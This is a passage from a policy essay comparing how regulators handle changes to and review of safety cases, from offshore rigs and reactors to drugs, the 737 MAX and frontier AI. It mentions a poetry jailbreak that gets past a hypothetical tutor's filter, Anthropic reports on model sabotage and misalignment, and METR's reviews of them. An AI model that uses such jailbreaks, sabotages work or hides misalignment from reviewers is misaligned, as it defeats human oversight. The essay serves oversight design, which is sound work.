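Whether a sentence in a safety case is true often depends on what the firm has built. Suppose the Agency ordered Marlow to add the words "The filter also blocks dangerous questions written as poems". Marlow could add them within a minute, but they would be false until its engineers had changed the filter. If the Agency instead directed Marlow to redo the test and rewrite the chapter, the revision would take longer, but Marlow couldn't comply properly without finding out what the filter does. It might also discover that the same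 weakness affects song lyrics, which nobody at the Agency had thought of.

The parts of a safety case depend on each other too. If an operator raises the number of people on a platform, it may have to change its calculations for the refuge, the lifeboats and the evacuation time. An official who rewrote one paragraph could easily miss others that needed to change. The operator's engineers could miss them as well, but they have the calculations and remain responsible for the result.

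When the regulator leaves the draft to the firm, the firm can do the least it thinks the regulator will accept. Marlow might answer a direction about poetry by adding a test of ten limericks. The Agency would have to reject that and explain what was wrong, and Marlow might then submit a test of twenty. A regulator can make this less likely by stating in the direction what the revision has to show, such as a refusal rate on questions that Marlow hasn't seen, without saying how to achieve it.

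The problem Gottlieb described also arises with exact wording. A company may know that doctors will misread a phrase, or that a warning applies only to one dose, and the FDA's procedure allows for this by giving the company 30 days to propose something better. Unlike in 2001, the FDA can now listen to Merck's objections, accept the useful ones and then order the text it thinks is right.

A regulator can combine different methods. When students found the poetry trick, the Agency could have ordered Marlow to show teachers and parents an Agency-written warning the same week and to block questions about toxic chemicals until further notice. It could then have given Marlow thirty days to work out why the filter failed and rewrite the chapter on safeguards.

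## Changes the license holder may make itself

After Marlow rewrites its chapter on safeguards, its engineers go back to improving the chemistry tutor. They fix a bug in the filter, add a quiz on the periodic table and retrain the model on a new textbook. If the Agency had to accept every such change first, Marlow would have to leave the bug in place while it waited. But if the Agency had no say, Marlow could win its license with a careful safety case and then gradually replace it with a careless one. Marlow could also change the tutor without updating the safety case, which would then describe a version no longer in use.

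Licensing laws separate the changes a firm may make itself from material changes, which the regulator must accept first. The firm usually decides which changes are material.

### Three months' notice

British offshore safety cases are supposed to be "living" documents that operators keep up to date, according to official guidance quoted in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* by OEUK, the industry's trade association. Regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires an operator to revise its safety case "when appropriate", without waiting for an order. A revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

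The operator has to send the regulator the safety case, with the revisions marked, at least three months before it wants to make them. The notice period is six weeks for a combined operation, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform, and the regulator can shorten either period. If the regulator hasn't answered after three months, the operator still can't make the revisions.

The regulations classify only a few changes. Moving a production platform to a new location or converting it to another use is always a material change, while a well operation never is. For other changes, the Health and Safety Executive advised in *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written under an earlier version of the regulations, that a change is material if it is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original safety case. That includes changes that warrant a review of how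 the operator controls risk, even if the review leaves those controls unchanged.

HSE's examples include new technology, a larger quantity of oil and gas on board, and keeping a platform in use beyond its design life. A new owner or a major change of contractor can also count, even if the equipment stays the same. An AI developer that handed its overnight monitoring to a contractor would make a similar change without altering the model.

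The operator decides whether a change is material. HSE issued its advice because some operators still found this decision difficult, and it encourages them to ask when in doubt. HSE can challenge their decision, call in a safety case for inspection at any time, or direct a revision.

When HSE reviews a material change, it mainly assesses the parts of the safety case that changed. After several years of such changes, the chapters might no longer fit together, even though each could be sound on its own. Regulation 23 of the 2015 regulations therefore requires the operator to thoroughly review the whole safety case within five years of its first acceptance, and at least every five years after that. The operator sends the regulator a summary of the review within 28 days of finishing it.

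A material change doesn't restart the five-year period between reviews, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. HSE wants the review team to include people who neither operate the installation nor maintain its safety case. It can also order an early review, and is most likely to do so if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

"Material" leaves a lot to judgment. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives reactor operators a more detailed test in section 50.59 of its rules, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). The section covers changes to the plant and procedures described in the final safety analysis report, the safety document for an American reactor.

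An operator must get a license amendment first if a change would affect the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license itself. It must also get one if the answer to any of these eight questions is yes:

1. Would an accident that the report already covers become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
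3. Would the consequences of an accident that the report covers become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of such a malfunction become more than minimally worse?
5. Could the change cause a type of accident that the report doesn't cover?
6. Could it make safety equipment malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover?
7. Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
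8. Would the operator depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses?

An operator replacing a pump with a newer one of the same capacity could probably answer no to all eight questions. Suppose it instead replaced the separate controls on two backup pumps with two copies of the same software. Each copy might be more reliable than the old controls, but one bug could now stop both pumps at once. The operator might then have to answer yes to question six.

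Question eight limits when an operator that wants to show a change is safe can switch to a more flattering way of calculating the risk. The operator may alter part of its method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or adopt another method that the NRC has approved for that purpose. AI developers have the same temptation to switch methods when a model does badly on one test of dangerous abilities and better on another.

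The NRC (1999) introduced the words "more than minimal" to the rule. Before that, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident could raise one. The new wording spares operators and officials some pointless applications, but people can disagree about what is minimal.

When an operator concludes that a change doesn't need a license amendment, it must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its reasoning. A separate rule requires it to keep the safety report up to date. The NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval.

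The operator measures each new change against the report as modified by earlier changes, including those made since the report was last updated. This is sensible because an engineer needs to know how a new valve will work in today's plant. But it also means many small increases in risk could add up, even though each was minimal at the time.

The NRC may also learn too late about a change that mattered. Southern California Edison used section 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It concluded that the redesign needed no advance approval from the NRC, apart from some changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company permanently closed the plant the following year. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed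 chances to notice weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A full license review might also have missed the design error.

### Adding a warning without permission

Under the British rule, an operator must wait for acceptance before making a material change, even one that would make the platform safer. A three-month delay might be tolerable for a better fire pump, but people could die if a drug company had to wait that long to act on a newly discovered deadly side effect.

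American drug companies normally need the FDA's approval before they change a label. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the eCFR, contains an exception (an NDA is a new drug application). As soon as the FDA receives its filing, a company with newly acquired information can add or strengthen a warning, make the dosing instructions safer, or delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. It can't use the exception to weaken a warning. Changes to the summary at the top of the label, which may be all a busy doctor reads, mostly have to wait for approval.

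This exception is separate from the FDA's power to order new wording, and it became the central issue in a case about an injection given to Diana Levine, a professional musician. She went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000, and a physician assistant gave her the antinausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", meaning injected straight into a vein. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

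Phenergan's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but had no specific warning about IV push. Giving the drug through a drip would have removed almost all the risk, because a drip doesn't flow properly if the needle has missed the vein. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that federal law barred her claim because the FDA had approved the label.

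In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. The majority held that a manufacturer is always responsible for its label, whatever the FDA has approved. Wyeth could have added a stronger warning on its own. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and a new analysis of old reports can count as new information. The FDA could have rejected the warning afterward, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that it would have.

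The label's history also shows why a company shouldn't rely on its regulator to start a change. In 1987 the FDA suggested different wording about injections into an artery, and Wyeth submitted it the next year. The FDA didn't respond until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the old text. A quick answer probably wouldn't have saved Levine's arm, because the proposed wording was no stronger than the old, but a company with an urgent warning to add couldn't have counted on a prompt reply.

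The federal government had sided with Wyeth. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* argued that the FDA already knew about the risk and had weighed it when approving the label. It also argued that too many warnings can put doctors off a useful treatment, and that the approval wouldn't settle much if a company could rewrite the label the next day using facts the FDA had already considered.

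A regulator may have considered a restriction and had good reasons not to require it, so it is reasonable to worry about letting a license holder add one to any safety document itself. Allowing such changes only when they are based on newly acquired information addresses much of this worry. The FDA (2008) included that limit in its rule before the Supreme Court decided the case, and also required enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. In *Hickey v Hospira Incorporated* (2024), the court made the manufacturer prove that its information didn't qualify as newly acquired, so a company can't escape a lawsuit just by saying that it had learned nothing new.

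Responsibility for a label depends on being able to change it, though. Makers of generic drugs have to copy the brand-name label, and in 2011 the Supreme Court decided that patients couldn't sue them for failing to strengthen it. A firm that builds its product on another developer's model might likewise argue that it isn't responsible for a safety case it can't change.

Under a similar rule for AI, Marlow could block poems on the day students discovered the trick and send the Agency its revised chapter afterward. But it isn't always obvious which changes make an AI product safer. If Marlow blocked every question about toxic gases, a student could no longer learn from the tutor that she shouldn't mix bleach with ammonia.

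### Approving an update before it exists

An exception for stronger warnings doesn't help AI companies much, since they mostly want to improve their products. Drug companies can also ask the FDA to approve the tests they will use to check a certain type of manufacturing change, and may then be able to make the change with less review. The FDA now does something similar for AI medical devices, where the change is often an update to the model.

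Since December 2022, a federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the updates in the plan without the new application each would normally need. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

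The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance says the description should contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should also state how often the manufacturer expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The method, which the FDA calls the modification protocol, has four components. First, the manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data out of training. Second, it specifies which parts of the model it may change in retraining. Third, it sets the tests and pass marks in advance. Fourth, it plans how it will release the update, tell users and watch for problems. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and drop the update.

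In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an AI model in an intensive care unit monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original.

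The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The manufacturer collects data, retrains the model and tests it as the plan requires. False alarms fall significantly, and the results show that the model still catches at least 93% of emergencies. The manufacturer can update the label, tell the hospitals and release the new version without asking the FDA.

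Now suppose that, after another round of retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can predict instability before it begins. Nobody planned this, and it could be very useful. But the plan has no test for predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application before it can market the software for that purpose.

An update can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carried it out. In another example, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The company does so, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It therefore has to submit a new application, even though the FDA had approved that kind of change.

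The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If the intensive care software only had to stay within two points of the previous version, it could fall from 95% to 85% over five updates and still pass each time. Comparing it with the original prevents that drift, which section 50.59 doesn't address as directly.

A company can't use a plan to change the device's intended use, and it will generally need another application to change the plan itself. The current guidance includes a flowchart to help companies work out when they need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

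Whether a plan is safe also depends on how well the FDA examined the first version. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) criticizes the agency for relying less on checks before sale and more on monitoring afterward, which he thinks it has often done poorly. He counts 1,247 approved AI devices, 96% of which went through a fast route based on similarity to an existing device, with no general requirement for clinical tests. A change control plan at least commits the manufacturer to tests, but an update can still be mediocre if it only matches a mediocre original.

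### When the firm classifies a change wrongly

Under all four rules, the firm makes the first decision about whether a change needs permission, because a regulator can't classify a change it hasn't heard about. The rules differ more in what the regulator finds out and what happens if the firm decides wrongly.

| Type of change | What the regulator receives | If the firm was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case | A marked-up copy of any revision the firm considers material, and a summary of each full review | A material revision has no effect without acceptance, and the regulator can direct a new one |
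| Nuclear plant | A brief report at least every 24 months | The firm has made a change without the license amendment it needed |
| Stronger drug warning | A filing before the firm uses the new label | The FDA can reject the change, while a firm that failed to warn may have to pay injured patients |
| AI medical device with a plan | The plan in advance, and a summary of the updates in any later application | The firm is generally selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction |

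Some of these penalties are severe, but they apply only if someone notices the mistake. A firm that wrongly treats a small change as material loses some time, while one that wrongly treats a material change as small gets to market sooner and may never be caught. OpenAI has a similar incentive when it forecasts whether a training run needs a safety case.

A written evaluation helps because the firm has to commit to its reasons before anyone knows how the change will turn out. If the new steam generator leaks, an inspector can check whether the operator considered vibration. The evaluation would be even more useful if the regulator got it before the change took effect.

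The FDA already has a procedure of this kind for moderate changes in how a company makes a drug. The company files a description and waits 30 days before it distributes the drug. During that time, the FDA can tell it that the change needs full approval. The company still classifies the change first, but the regulator can correct a mistake before any patient takes the drug. An AI regulator could do the same with a shorter wait, provided it had enough staff to read the filings. If it didn't, the waiting period would just be a slower way of letting firms decide for themselves. (California lets frontier developers publish a materially changed safety framework after they have changed it.)

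### Retraining, new tools and new users

Suppose Marlow plans three changes for one autumn. In September it will retrain the tutor on a new syllabus. In October it will let the tutor order laboratory supplies for schools. Only pupils with a school account can use the tutor until November, when Marlow will open it to anyone with an email address.

The September update suits a change control plan. The Agency could approve the tests and pass marks in the spring, and Marlow could then retrain the tutor whenever the syllabus changed. Each time, Marlow would have to repeat the nerve agent test, including the poems, and compare the results with those of the original tutor.

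Retraining can have unplanned effects, though, as it did with the intensive care software. In that example, the manufacturer needed a new application because it wanted to sell the software for a new purpose, but users of a general-purpose model will find new abilities even if nobody advertises them. A model can also get worse in ways that have little to do with the update's purpose. If OpenAI had tested only for better coding, it might have released the successor to GPT-6 Astra that it cancelled.

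A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to include tests for dangerous abilities and bad behavior that the developer doesn't expect an update to change. If any of those results changed by more than a set amount, the advance approval would no longer cover the update. The developer should also have to answer the fifth nuclear question, which is whether the update could cause a type of accident that the safety case doesn't cover. This is hard to answer for a model with millions of users, but a written answer would give the regulator something to challenge.

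Marlow's October change needs acceptance first because a tutor that could only describe a dangerous chemical can now buy one, even if the model is exactly the same. Requiring acceptance for every new tool would be excessive, and the FDA's guidance suggests a way to avoid it. In one of its examples, the manufacturer of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions has a plan that lets it add any smartphone whose camera meets set specifications, if the software works as well on that phone. The Agency could likewise approve a class of harmless tools, such as calculators and reference books that the tutor can read but not edit.

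Opening the tutor to the public in November is also a material change. When the manufacturer of the skin software wants to offer it directly to patients, the FDA's guidance calls for a new application, because use by patients brings risks that the plan didn't cover. Marlow's safety case may have relied on teachers to notice strange questions, and people using the tutor at home would have no teacher to do this.

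Three months' notice would be long for changes such as adding a tool or a new group of users, but British regulators can shorten the period, and they mostly review only what has changed. A developer also usually knows about such changes in advance. If the regulator already had access to the model and staff who knew the safety case, it could perhaps decide within two or three weeks.

The advance approval would be harder to write for a frontier model than for Marlow's tutor. The FDA can hold a device to its intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and business customers connect it to tools its developer has never seen. The limits would have to depend on the model's abilities and access, such as its scores on hacking tests or whether it can spend money. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues had a limit of this sort, because it covered only a year of expected improvement.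 A change control plan would add tests to check whether that forecast was still right.

Developers should be able to tighten safeguards immediately and explain afterward, as drug companies can with warning labels. They would also need to review the whole safety case much more often than every five years, because within that time they would probably have retired every model it originally covered.

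## Independent review of the document

Every power described so far depends on someone reading the safety case closely enough to find its flaws. The Agency rejected Marlow's first draft because a reviewer noticed that Marlow had run the nerve agent test only in English. If she had skimmed that chapter, or kept quiet because she hoped for a job at Marlow, the Agency would have had no reason to use its legal powers.

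A review is independent if the people doing it didn't write the document and don't answer to those who did. Firms and regulators often use the word more loosely.

### Whom the reviewer answers to

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays them | What they can see | Whether their findings bind anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team in the firm | The firm | Potentially everything, unless managers restrict it | Only if the firm's own rules give them a veto |
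| An outside assessor the firm pays | Usually the firm | Whatever the contract allows | Only if a law or contract makes approval depend on them |
| Employees acting for the regulator | The firm pays them and usually picks them, sometimes with the regulator's approval | Much of what their colleagues see | Yes, unless the regulator overrules them |
| The regulator's own experts | The regulator, though it may charge the firm for their time | Whatever the law lets them demand and they know to ask for | Yes, once the regulator adopts them |

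A team inside the firm can ask the engineers directly what went wrong in a test, but its members, like the OpenAI employees who write dissents, still have to work with the people they criticize. Publishing their review helps a little, because outsiders can see whether they disagreed with anything. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Two Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later contain.

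An outside assessor has other clients and so, at least in principle, can withstand losing one. But if the firm under review chooses the assessor, a harsh one may not get a second contract. Who chooses the assessor matters more here than who pays. American reactor companies pay for the NRC's reviewers by the hour, but they can't replace a strict reviewer with a more lenient one.

A developer's employees who review for the regulator have good access and legal authority, but they can find it hard to disagree with their boss. The regulator's own experts don't have that problem, but they have the least direct access to the evidence, and there are seldom enough of them. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of people and procedures for reviewing safety cases among the main obstacles to using them for frontier AI.

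AI models are a newer kind of reviewer that doesn't fit the table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of whether such models might be dangerously misaligned. Claude may well catch errors that people miss, but it would be a poor choice of reviewer if the assessment were wrong, because Claude itself might then be misaligned.

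### The Nimrod

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The fuel had probably overflowed during midair refueling. The crew couldn't reach the fire, that part of the aircraft had no system for putting it out, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

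From 2001 to 2005, BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. BAE's predecessor companies had installed the hot pipe and the refueling equipment, so BAE was checking its predecessors' work for dangerous mistakes. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE handed over its part in 2004 with 40% of the hazards left "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which later destroyed the aircraft, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much it had left undone, and gave the impression that the work was ready to sign off.

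As the customer, the project team should have caught this, but it had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ should have caught it too, but it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, then signed off on the safety case without having read any of BAE's reports. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

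QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, the main author, but it answered to the project team, which had its own reasons for wanting the work finished. The part of the ministry responsible for equipment was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, a former senior officer recalls that by 2004 people who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets rather than airworthiness. The ministry had also abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and stopped doing full airworthiness audits, so there were fewer people above the team to notice a bad safety case.

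Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Inquiries often find that an accident was preventable, partly because investigators already know where to look. But a reviewer wouldn't have needed hindsight to ask about hazard H73, because BAE's own report listed it without a proper assessment.

A conventional audit might not have helped either. In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of safety cases tend to check the process instead of the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a safety case, that the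 handover meetings took place and that the independent adviser had signed.

The review also recommended that the ministry stop outsourcing safety cases to industry. Either the regulator or the armed services would write them, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that its old safety case existed. Having the services write safety cases follows Cullen's reasoning about oil companies, since the services operate the aircraft. But Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the document, which would leave the regulator judging its own work.

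The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new and independent airworthiness authority, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement that December.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has long let people in the aircraft industry do some of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a unit of its employees could decide, on the FAA's behalf, that a part of the aircraft met the rules. Boeing selected, paid and managed these reviewers. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

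There are good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials did, and much of the work was routine. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do everything itself. According to a June 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

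The trouble came from software called MCAS. The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep maneuvers. MCAS compensated by moving the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers paid it little attention.

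In 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also operate at low speeds. The new version could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents to the FAA explaining the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know either. Boeing had asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they had agreed.

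MCAS took its readings from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. Bad readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both times it repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its own investigation in September 2020. It reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of employees in this role. Of the respondents, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported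 it.

The reviewers inside Boeing had access to the evidence but needed a safe way to pass on what they knew. Their FAA counterparts needed to hear about changes to a system they had stopped looking at.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed who controls the employees and what the company has to disclose. The FAA must now approve the individuals a large manufacturer selects and assign its own specialists to advise them. Managers may not interfere with their work or their contacts at the FAA.

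A manufacturer must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, explain how it might fail, and report later changes. This applies even if the FAA has delegated the work. The FAA can't delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The disclosure rule would probably have done the most good in 2016, because it doesn't rely on a brave employee. The other protections are weaker than they look while the firm still manages employees' careers. An expert panel that Congress set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

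An understaffed AI regulator might be tempted to delegate in the same way. A Marlow employee acting for the Agency would at least know whether her colleagues had run the nerve agent test three times or nine, but she might not tell the Agency if Marlow decided her bonus.

### METR and Anthropic

The best recent evidence on outside review of frontier AI comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR is more independent than most assessors a firm brings in. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though it accepts free model access and computing credits from the companies it works with. But Anthropic invited it in and set the terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't.

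The terms of the reviews varied a lot during 2026. In March, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy and some other material to review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review, so METR wrote a second review of the revised version and said it expected the public version to match it.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating AI research and concluded that it didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR's research suggested that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

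Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and showed it some nonpublic evidence. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the existing text and one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR had no formal power, but it got Anthropic to rework its argument, or at least to plan to. However, the review came about three months after the report. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to that model.

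METR reviewed two sections of the August report under quite different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That's to Anthropic's credit, but a veto still makes every published review a little less reassuring, because readers don't know whether a more critical one would have been published.

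The other section, on automated research, got much closer attention. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on Anthropic's internal data. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed the people building them. Its access was limited, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it got more than it had expected.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. In August, it wrote in the public version of its report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the factor might plausibly have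 passed two already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports METR's calculation that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' findings, went further and wrote that it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

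The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But when a company has promised to act at a threshold of two, readers need to know whether it thinks it is at 1.2 or 1.97, and how sure it is. They could not have learned this from the public report alone.

METR reported its findings in the roughly 100-page *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before METR could publish the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

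Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to progress faster. This is a serious reason, because METR's main worry was the speed of progress. But it justifies keeping the evidence only from competitors, not from a public authority that can keep it confidential. ONR's inspectors already read plenty of confidential material about reactors. Officials who can read the same 100 pages as METR don't have to rely on its account of them.

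McCandlish also promised a new report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it was progressing. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore reached the conclusion that METR's findings pointed to, but did not concede that METR was right about July.

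METR couldn't have made Anthropic do this. Its reviews aren't binding, and the threshold is part of a policy that Anthropic wrote and can amend. The company had updated that threshold in its August report. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank. But those rules are meant to protect investors, and they don't give a safety reviewer any way to demand a better risk report.

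### Arguing that the system is dangerous

Most reviewers begin with the developer's argument and look for flaws in it. In a 2024 paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed a more adversarial process. Those judging a safety case would also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous to deploy, which would make the decision a bit like a trial of the AI system.

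A reviewer who has to write the risk case can't just sign a form. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it. Its reviewers would have found it much harder to write ten pages on how the aircraft might catch fire without reading those reports, and hazard H73 would have been an obvious place to start. The proposal also addresses confirmation bias more directly than asking authors to doubt themselves, because the reviewer's professional pride then depends on arguing the risks well.

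Feakins and colleagues object that Clymer and his co-authors cover the idea only briefly, that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that a risk case was originally meant to replace the safety case, not accompany it. The history is right, but it concerns a different document with the same name. Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was a single, shorter document that would describe an aircraft's risks and how to manage them. He chose the name so that the people writing it would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He wasn't proposing that one person argue for the aircraft and another against it, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether that would work. Nobody seems to have tested that approach properly for frontier AI either.

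A reviewer's access to information would limit what she could challenge. An FAA engineer arguing in 2017 that the 737 MAX was dangerous could have criticized MCAS for relying on one sensor, but if he had only the certification documents, he would have been criticizing the weaker version of the software they described. METR reviewed the August report twice. With only the report, Jurkovic and colleagues could question its reasoning, but METR needed internal data to establish that Anthropic was moving faster than it had told the public. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they aren't directly comparable, but it would be strange if access made no difference.

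A reviewer also needs some protection against the developer choosing what she sees. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game them.

Time may be an even bigger problem. METR needed 11 weeks and a good deal of cooperation to examine one question at one company. A full risk case for a frontier model would also have to cover hacking, biological weapons and the model's own behavior. The reviewer could start while the model was still in training. She could also sample the document, as ONR's inspectors did, and focus on the two or three claims that the rest of the case depends on.

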